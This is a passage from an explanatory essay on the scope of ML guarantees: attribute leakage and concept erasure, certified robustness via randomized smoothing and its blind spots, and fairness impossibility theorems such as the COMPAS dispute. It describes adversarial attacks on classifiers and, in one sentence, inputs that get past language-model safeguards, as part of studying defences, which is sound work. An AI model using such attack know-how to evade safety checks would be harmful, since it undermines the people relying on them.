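The experiments test whether attributes people care about leak in practice, which the theorem leaves open. The main ones use LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs with labels such as "Smiling", "Male" and "HeavyMakeup". The researchers chose twelve attributes they expected to be subjective enough to meet the assumption. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then tried to infer another from its last layer, and repeated each experiment five times. The attacker trained a classifier on a fifth of the photographs, with their labels.

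For every task, the attacker's inference gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on the task itself. The inference gain counts only what the attacker learned beyond what the task label reveals. A network trained to detect smiles helped the attacker infer the attribute "White", and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender.

The researchers then tried to censor the attribute that leaked most by using gradient reversal, in which a second classifier is trained to recover the attribute and the network is trained to make that classifier fail. This reduced the leakage of that attribute, but the leakage of another attribute then exceeded the task's own gain, which the researchers call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

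The pattern also appeared with a different network, with earlier layers, and with gradients, the updates that devices send when they train a model together. It also appeared in tabular data, in 5,202,376 hospital records from Texas. On the Adult dataset, the network predicted income and used another censoring method, maximum-entropy training. The attacker's gain exceeded the network's for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex).

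These results are more worrying than the ticket because the attributes are ordinary. But the comparison doesn't show how much an attacker learns in absolute terms. If a network does only slightly better than guessing at its own task, a small leak is enough to exceed that gain. The paper shows most gains as coloured grids and gives few exact figures in its text.

### Hiding one attribute named in advance

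A company can still promise to hide one particular attribute. For instance, if hats are equally common among people with curved and straight mouths, a phone that sends only the shape of the mouth reveals nothing about whether the person wears a hat. But if everyone with a curved mouth wore a hat and nobody else did, the phone could not send anything useful without also revealing who wears a hat.

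*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when this is possible. Roughly, some change in the mix of photographs must alter how common the task's labels are without altering how common the sensitive attribute is. When the condition holds, a representation can carry information about the label while remaining completely independent of the sensitive attribute.

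*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive when engineers remove one concept, such as gender, from a representation. If X is the original representation and A is the concept, the erased representation can retain at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For an evenly split yes-or-no concept that is fully determined by X, this is one bit less than the information in X. The limit is not always attainable. According to the paper, many methods also hide a concept only from linear classifiers, and a non-linear one can still recover it. Anyone who claims to have removed gender should therefore specify which attackers the claim covers.

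No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to answer Stadler and colleagues directly, though one may exist. Much of the later work concerns attributes chosen in advance. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) tests its method one attribute at a time, on selected labels from Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity photographs. *RESFL* (2025) limits what a representation reveals about one sensitive attribute, and states that this does not guarantee differential privacy for the training algorithm. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for language models that run partly on a server, in which the data sent to the server cannot reveal more about the output than about the prompt. This result concerns total leakage, so it does not show that any information beyond the task must leak.

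Stadler and colleagues suggest that a definition covering only attributes an attacker could identify efficiently might allow a better trade-off. Such a definition might exclude contrived attributes, but it would no longer guarantee that "nothing else" is revealed.

A company that says its product shares only task-relevant information may mean one of three things. It may mean that it hid gender, which is sometimes possible. It may mean that nobody can reconstruct the photograph, but an attacker can predict an attribute without recovering the whole record, which is why *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats reconstruction and attribute inference as separate tests. If the company means that nobody can infer anything else, the theorem is good reason to disbelieve the claim wherever the labels are uncertain.

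### Which attributes does a system expose?

Suppose a job applicant wonders whether an employer's smile detector reveals her ethnicity. If the detector is useful and its labels are uncertain, the theorem implies that it must leak information beyond the label, but does not establish whether that information includes her ethnicity. The theorem therefore answers the scope test for the general promise but not for the particular product.

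A published value of γ would be more informative because it limits every inference, but the limit would be weak. A detector with a usefulness factor of 1.8 must have a γ of at least 0.85, which allows the accuracy of guessing an evenly split attribute to rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

Stadler and colleagues accept that no provider can know every attribute that a task's label gives away. They suggest that providers test the most sensitive ones and tell users the results. This would help the applicant if ethnicity were one of the attributes tested, but she still would not know whether the label gives away any of the others.

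Providers would also need to choose their measure carefully, because reporting only the factor by which an attacker's accuracy rises could make complete exposure look harmless. If 1 per cent of people have a disease, an attacker who guesses that nobody has it is right 99 per cent of the time. A representation that revealed every patient would raise the attacker's accuracy to 100 per cent, a factor of only 1.01.

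## Robustness to small changes in the input

The least-privilege principle covers every attribute an attacker might guess, which is more than most useful systems can satisfy. Researchers who study robustness set a much narrower requirement, that a classifier's answer stay the same when someone changes the input slightly. They define "slightly" precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

Interest in small changes grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that people typically saw no difference, yet a leading image classifier gave the altered versions different labels. An input designed to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Engineers proposed many defences, but later work showed that most were weaker than first reported. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 such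 defences.

Testing alone cannot show that a model is robust to small changes in its input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", like the negative requirements of Saltzer and Schroeder. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one quickly.

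### Measuring the size of a change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let x be the original image and x′ a changed version. A classifier f is robust at x with radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a distance, and researchers use several:

- ℓ₀ counts how many numbers changed;
- ℓ₁ adds up the sizes of the changes;
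- ℓ₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number.

These measures can rank the same changes very differently. The table compares three changes to a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels.

| Change | ℓ₀ | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 pixels change by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
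| All 784 pixels change by 0.01 each | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The last change is by far the largest when measured by ℓ₀ and the smallest when measured by ℓ∞. A claim of robustness "up to 0.5" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

### Certifying a radius with random noise

A certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer stays constant within some radius of a particular input. For large neural networks, such proofs were out of reach until researchers found a way to avoid analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g:

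1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Let f label each noisy copy.
3. Return the most common label.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the cloud moves slightly, and the new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much.

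To turn this idea into a number, suppose there are only two labels, and f labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p. An attacker adds a change δ. Nobody knows how f behaves in detail, so Cohen and colleagues ask which of all the classifiers with the same p would lose the most "cat" votes when the cloud moves by δ. They show that it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only movement towards that boundary matters, so the problem has one dimension, and the probability of "cat" after the change is

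Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), this worst classifier gives "cat" more than half the votes, so the real one does too.

With more than two labels, let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. The certified radius is then

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

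If the noise has σ = 0.5, the top label has probability 0.9, and the runner-up has the remaining 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The table shows how the top label's worst-case probability falls toward 0.5 as the change to the input grows.

| ℓ₂ size of the change | Lowest possible probability of the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
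| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

### What a radius of 0.64 certifies

Cameras usually record brightness in steps from 0 to 255. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one brightness value by about 163 steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by 5 each. The certificate establishes that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within this radius of this particular photograph. It covers any attack program, including ones nobody has written yet, and it holds for any base classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates for recent work that the bounds depend only on the label's probability and the size of the change, whatever the architecture or the image.

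The certificate does not cover the base classifier used without noise, changes larger than 0.64, or any other photograph, which would need its own radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities alone, because any larger change would alter the smoothed answer of some base classifier with the same probabilities. The real classifier may well be robust to larger changes, but its behaviour beyond 0.64 is unknown.

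The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Engineers instead estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat", and they accept a 0.1 per cent chance of error, the lower bound is about 0.87 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.56.

For changes to pixel values, this definition does very well on the scope test, because a buyer can check whether a change is covered using only the two images and a pocket calculator. In the earlier example, the invented classifier company left dust on the lens unclassified. This certificate covers a speck that darkens 100 pixel values by 10 steps each, an ℓ₂ distance of 0.39, but not one that darkens 10 values by 80 steps each, a distance of 0.99.

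The classifier loses accuracy in exchange for the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ₂ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
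| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but also hides what is in the picture.

### Harmful changes outside the radius

Many changes that people would call small are large by these measures. If a digit 1 is drawn as a white bar, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, on a black background, moving it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels black and 20 white. The ℓ₂ distance is then √40, or about 6.3. Most people would not notice this change, but it is nearly ten times the certified radius in the earlier example.

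Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much rotating and shifting images reduces classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 per cent of their width and height. For each image, they tried all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted the classifier as correct only if it classified every version correctly. Some of the classifiers had been trained to resist small pixel changes, measured by ℓ∞.

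| Images | Training | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | against pixel changes | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | against pixel changes | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

The column for random changes matters even when nobody is attacking the classifier, since a camera can tilt by accident. On CIFAR-10, a single random rotation and shift reduced the standard classifier's accuracy by about a third. Training against pixel changes offered little protection, and on MNIST the classifier trained this way did far worse than the standard one in the worst case. The classifiers trained against pixel changes had no certificates, so the experiment does not refute any proof, but it shows that robustness to one kind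 of small change may not carry over to another.

Once engineers know about rotations and shifts, they can make classifiers more robust to them. Engstrom and colleagues trained classifiers on the worst of ten random versions of each image, then classified each new image by a vote over the predictions for several versions of it. Worst-case accuracy rose to 98 per cent on MNIST, 82 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent on ImageNet.

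An attacker can also leave the certified region without moving anything in the image, by changing every pixel slightly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the conversion between distance measures in *Position*, a paper on the gap between certificates and security. If an image consists of d numbers and all of them change by the same amount, an ℓ₂ certificate of radius R covers changes of up to R/√d each. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by less than half a brightness step. Changing every number by one full step, which nobody would see, gives an ℓ₂ distance of 1.52 and falls outside the certificate.

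In all these cases, a reader who does the arithmetic can tell from the definition that the threat is out of scope. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" will probably not do the arithmetic, and Cullen and colleagues worry that such a buyer may decide that no other security measure is necessary.

### Changes inside the radius that alter the picture

The definition assumes that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer the same. If the change does alter the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer before and after is wrong on at least one of the two inputs.

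If the radius is large enough, a classifier cannot be both robust and accurate. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a digit recogniser's answer has to stay constant under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.5. Any image can then be turned uniform grey by moving every pixel to 0.5. The recogniser would have to give the grey image the same label as a 3 and the same label as a 5, so it could not tell the two digits apart.

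A recogniser can still satisfy the definition at a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The images are almost purely black and white, so two different digits differ by nearly 1 in some pixel, and their regions of radius 0.4 need not overlap. But within that radius, a person can fade an unwanted stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the background from 0 to 0.4 wherever they want a new stroke.

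Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such changes alter what people see. Their program takes an image of a digit, searches for the most similar image of a different digit, and moves the first towards the second as far as the limit allows. They ran it on 100 MNIST images at each limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

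The researchers then ran a recogniser whose makers had proved that at least 87 per cent of test images would keep their correct original label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4.

| Images altered within 0.4 | People agreed on a new digit | Certified recogniser agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The recogniser kept the original label for 96 of the 100 images that the program had altered, so it behaved as promised. (The paper's introduction gives the recogniser's agreement with people on these images as 60 per cent instead of 63.) The proof was correct, but the alterations had made the original label wrong for many of these images.

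An undefended network did better on this kind of error. At a limit of 0.3, it agreed with people on 33 per cent of the images whose digit had changed, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. These percentages are rough because the program succeeded on only about a fifth of its 100 images at this limit, but the same pattern appeared across the defended models the team tried. The handmade images are also a deliberate worst case and don't show how often such changes happen by chance.

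Here the recogniser makes the error because it meets the definition. If it had correctly changed its answer from 3 to 5, it would have violated its guarantee. The company could publish a long and accurate list of threats outside the radius, such as rotation, shifts, fog and stickers, and readers still couldn't learn of this failure from it. They could find it only if the company stated the assumption behind the radius, that no permitted change alters the correct answer, and explained how it had checked this.

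Choosing a better radius solves only part of the problem. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an ℓ₂ change of 19, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple, and one that doesn't may react to the noise. Engineers can't simply invent a distance that matches human judgement either. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing one is as hard as the original classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the closest labelled example.

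How serious this is depends on the radius. The pineapple required a change of 19, but the certificate in the worked example extends only to 0.64, so a classifier could satisfy the certificate and still detect the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes, and they expect the problem to spread as methods improve. The problem is most likely to appear first in pictures where the important object is tiny, because a small change is enough to hide such an object.

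### Constant but wrong from the start

A certificate also does not show that the classifier's original label was correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with probability 0.75. With noise of 0.5, each image would receive a certified radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier had learned nothing. More worryingly, an image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees only that small changes will not alter the label the attacker caused.

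Researchers avoid this problem in their own tables by counting only images whose correct label they know, but a bank checking a customer's photograph has no correct label to compare with. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker who sees them, because they reveal where searching is pointless. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

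Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on defences had largely become a game unrelated to any real security concern. They identified more than fifty recent papers with the same rules: the attacker receives a random image and may change it by a small distance. Then they asked what attackers can do in practice, and sorted the possibilities by how much freedom they leave:

- *Indistinguishable change:* nobody may be able to see the difference from the original.
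- *Content-preserving change:* someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop or re-film it, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight.
- *Non-suspicious input:* a person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards don't notice.
- *Content-constrained input:* a spammer can write any email that still delivers the advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input:* a thief can hold anything at all in front of a stolen phone's camera.

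Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example for the first kind, which is the closest to the standard rules. Papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over would be easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works every time. They add that an attacker may not need to change anything, because any classifier with imperfect accuracy misclassifies some ordinary images, and a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this attack easier.

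Their own experiment supports the criticism. They took the best defence for MNIST at the time, which had survived many attacks within its ℓ∞ limit, and changed only the background around each digit. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a random straight line across the image also caused a misclassification, typically after six attempts.

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They call the small-distance model "highly limited" and agree that it does not match real threats perfectly. They argue that every defence should come with an explicit threat model that states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they write, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A spam filter's designers, for example, may care only about attackers who want to get spam through, and not about those who want to have honest mail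 blocked. Carlini and colleagues also follow Kerckhoffs in assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

Under their rule for critics, if the makers of a defence claim robustness to ℓ₂ changes of up to 1.5, someone who fools it with a different kind of change has done useful research but has not broken the defence. The exclusions in a specification therefore determine whether a new attack refutes a claim or only shows how little the claim covered. The handmade digits are an awkward case for this rule because they stay within the stated limit, and Tramèr and colleagues describe them as a break of the defence even though the proof is correct.

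Carlini and colleagues defend the narrow definition mainly because it is tractable. Everyone can measure the same thing, and a model that can't withstand tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors, who introduced the definition, meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the solutions did not seem to carry over.

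Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the two camps overlap. In the 2018 paper he gives his own view that research on small changes can be valuable basic science, and that designers should estimate how often attackers will appear. For example, in one of the paper's comparisons, a hardened model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the modelled kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

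The argument for a tractable test case is sound but limited. Failing the narrow test is strong evidence that a model is weak, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is secure. After the experiments with handmade digits, researchers also can't assume that increasing the radius never does harm.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

The advice from the 2018 and 2019 debate is now familiar. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates "are meaningful only under a defined threat model" and that readers can't compare them directly across threat models. Research on certificates has continued, mostly with the same distances.

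*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes smoothing as still the most widely used method that gives probabilistic guarantees. Engineers now often add a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before the classifier processes it. The paper addresses an older weakness, that smoothing uses the same noise level for every image. Low noise gives good accuracy at small radii and high noise at large radii, so no single level gives good accuracy at both.

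Their system uses one smoothed model to choose the noise level and another to label the image. Each needs its own certificate, because a small change to the image could otherwise alter the choice of noise level. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the total permitted probability of error is the sum of theirs. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the extra step adds about 60 per cent to the computation.

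A rival approach proves robustness without random sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose outputs never change by more than the input does, so if the top label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. They trained networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet. At an ℓ₂ radius of 1, their best network has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent and labels 41.0 per cent of unaltered images correctly. At the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), another network reaches 41.2 and 57.0 per cent on the same two measures.

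These are records for this type of network, but the 2019 smoothing method already had a certified accuracy of 37 per cent at radius 1. The newer guarantee is stronger because it has no chance of error from sampling, but a classifier that offers it at that radius gets most ordinary photographs wrong.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 81.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₁ radius of 3. The best earlier result in its comparison is 29.2 per cent. The new method calculates the effect of noise using a simplified, locally linear version of the model instead of relying on the usual sampling. The two figures are comparable only if the proof accounts for the difference between the simplified model and the real one.

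These improvements do not change what a certificate means. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as currently presented, may provide "more security theater than actual security". They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none and that current users are experts who understand the limits. They agree that a certificate can help, but expect non-experts to read "guaranteed" as a blanket promise and neglect other precautions. This expectation rests on an argument about how people are likely to react, not on a study of buyers. They propose that researchers explain what a radius means for a particular dataset, since there might be many other genuine images within a distance of 2, or none.

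### Why language models lack an agreed radius

The definition of robustness for images requires a distance between inputs, a limit on that distance and an answer that stays constant within the limit. All three are hard to specify for a language model.

The number of edits between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Changing "now" to "not" in "The patient may now take aspirin" alters one letter and reverses the advice, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the advice the same. Both kinds of failure from image classification therefore occur even at the smallest possible change. Researchers have certified some classifiers of text and other sequences against changes within a limited edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. This guarantee is better suited to filtering misspelled spam than to tasks where a word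 such as "not" changes the correct output.

It is also unclear what a limit on changes to a chatbot's input would represent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that limits on changes reflect practical constraints, such as valid pixel values or the need to escape notice, and let researchers compare results under the same conditions. A person typing to a chatbot usually faces no such constraint and has no original message to stay close to, so their input is often what Gilmer and colleagues call unconstrained. The inputs people find that get past a language model's safeguards need not resemble any ordinary request.

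Finally, people seldom want a constant answer from a language model. Two good replies to the same question may share few words, and a small change to the question may call for a different reply. A developer could instead promise that the model will never give a certain kind of harmful answer, whatever the input, but would first have to define "harmful answer" clearly enough for the reader to recognise one.

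## Fairness criteria for classifiers

Most fairness criteria compare how a classifier treats groups of people, whereas a robustness certificate concerns one photograph at a time. Anyone with a record of the classifier's decisions and their outcomes can check these criteria by counting. Researchers have proved that some of the criteria conflict, so if a classifier meets one, a reader can sometimes infer that it fails another.

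The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) describes the dispute in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and her analysis of the data supports both findings.

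### Three criteria and one table of counts

Suppose a court uses a tool that rates each defendant as high or low risk. Groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each. The base rate, the share who go on to reoffend, is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated high risk (true positives) | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk (false negatives) | 150 | 90 |
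| Did not reoffend, rated high risk (false positives) | 150 | 90 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk (true negatives) | 350 | 610 |

The three most common criteria use these counts in different ways:

- *Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires the tool to rate the same share of each group as high risk. Here the shares are 50 and 30 per cent, so the tool fails.
- *Equal error rates* requires two equalities. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk, which is 30 per cent in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it rates as high risk. This is 150 out of 500 in group A (30 per cent) but 90 out of 700 in group B (about 13 per cent), so the tool fails here too.
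- *Equal predictive value*, or predictive parity, requires that a high-risk rating be right equally often. It is right for 350 out of 500 people in group A and 210 out of 300 in group B, or 70 per cent in both. The tool passes.

The company that sells this tool could truthfully advertise that its ratings mean the same thing in both groups, even though a law-abiding defendant in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in group B.

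### Why the criteria conflict

The company could not fix the false positive rates without giving up something else. Let p be the base rate in a group of N people, PPV the predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then pN people reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR)pN of them as high risk. For each of these true positives there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

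FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

With a predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the false positive rate is 0.3 times the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders (0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.3). It is therefore 1 × 0.3, or 30 per cent, when the base rate is 50 per cent, and 3/7 × 0.3, or about 13 per cent, when the base rate is 30 per cent. If a tool identifies some reoffenders and has the same predictive value and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ unless it makes no false positives.

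The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 13 per cent by rating fewer of its members as high risk. But if the predictive value stayed at 70 per cent, the tool would miss 70 per cent of reoffenders in group A, compared with 30 per cent in group B.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The gap that ProPublica reported was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

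Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no rating. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 40 per cent of the people with a score of 0.4 reoffend.
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
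3. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three criteria only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy this equation for two different base rates only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

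Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions still conflict when they only have to hold approximately. A tool can nearly meet all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The result holds however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human judges.

### What a reader can infer from the proof

These impossibility theorems provide a negative guarantee even if the vendor doesn't write one. If a judge reads that a tool has equal predictive value across groups, and knows that the groups' base rates differ, the judge can conclude without testing that the tool's error rates are unequal across groups unless it produces no false positives.

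The theorems do not establish how much harm the inequality causes, which depends on what the court does with the rating. Chouldechova works out a simple case in which high-risk defendants get longer sentences. If they get three years and the rest get one, law-abiding people in group A serve on average 2 × (0.30 − 0.13), or about 0.34 years (four months), longer than those in group B. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and the same gap would then give group A more help.

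The table also depends on how the outcomes were recorded. Courts usually observe whether a person is arrested again, not whether they commit another crime. If the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, the group's measured base rate is too high, and none of the calculations above will reveal the error.

### An early catalogue of failures

Several years before the COMPAS dispute, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had argued that demographic parity is not enough. They described cases in which it holds although the outcome is "blatantly unfair" from an individual's point of view. An appendix catalogues discriminatory practices that a good definition should prevent:

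- *redlining*, in which a business refuses to serve a neighbourhood where a minority lives, and *reverse redlining*, in which it seeks out that neighbourhood to sell worse terms;
- discrimination through *redundant encodings*, data such as shopping habits that reveal a person's group even after someone has deleted the column for race;
- cutting off business with a segment of the population in which the protected group is unusually common;
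- doing business with the wrong members of the protected group, possibly to prove a point;
- *reverse tokenism*, in which a business turns away a qualified outsider so that it can point to that person when it turns away members of the protected group.

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) explains how a decision-maker can select the wrong people and still satisfy demographic parity. Suppose a firm hires 10 of its 100 male applicants after careful interviews, then picks 10 of its 100 female applicants at random. The hiring rates are equal. A year later, the women it hired have performed worse on average, and the firm cites this as a reason to hire fewer women. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

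The catalogue is a better negative statement than most out-of-scope lists because it describes how things go wrong, so a regulator who has read it knows what to look for. But it is still a list, and Dwork and colleagues introduce it with the word "including", which implies that it may be incomplete.

They therefore proposed a rule that covers every pair of people. It needs a distance d(u, v) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, such as repaying a loan. If the classifier approves u with probability p_u and v with probability p_v, the rule requires

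|p_u − p_v| ≤ d(u, v).

If the distance between two applicants is 0.1, their chances of approval can differ by at most ten percentage points, whatever groups they belong to. The rule generalises differential privacy, replacing databases with people. It would pass the scope test for unequal treatment if readers had the distance measure, but there is no agreed way to measure how similar two borrowers are. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying access to such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could supply one and keep it open to public debate.

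### Subgroups formed by combining attributes

Group criteria can also miss people who belong to two groups at once. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a population is evenly divided by race and by gender, and a classifier approves only black men and white women.

| Approval rate | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
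| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every black woman and still show perfect parity when an auditor compares men with women and black people with white people. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for making classifiers fair often satisfy a fairness criterion for each attribute but violate it substantially for combinations of attributes.

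Checking every combination of two protected attributes is easy, but 18 yes-or-no attributes have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in general, even when the subgroups have a simple form. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods can often find one. On a dataset with 18 protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues used such methods to train a reasonably accurate classifier with roughly equal false positive rates across a large family of subgroups. But if such a search finds no unfairly treated subgroup, the auditor cannot be sure that none exists.

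An auditor can't demand fairness for every possible subgroup, because the people an imperfect classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup that it treats badly. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the auditor to specify a family of subgroups in advance. A reader can check that family to see whether the audit covers, for example, black women over 60.

### Effects after the decision

The criteria so far compare decisions at a single moment. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) ask whether the group that a criterion is meant to protect ends up better off. In their model, a bank lends to people according to their credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, and Liu and colleagues calculate how the group's average score changes.

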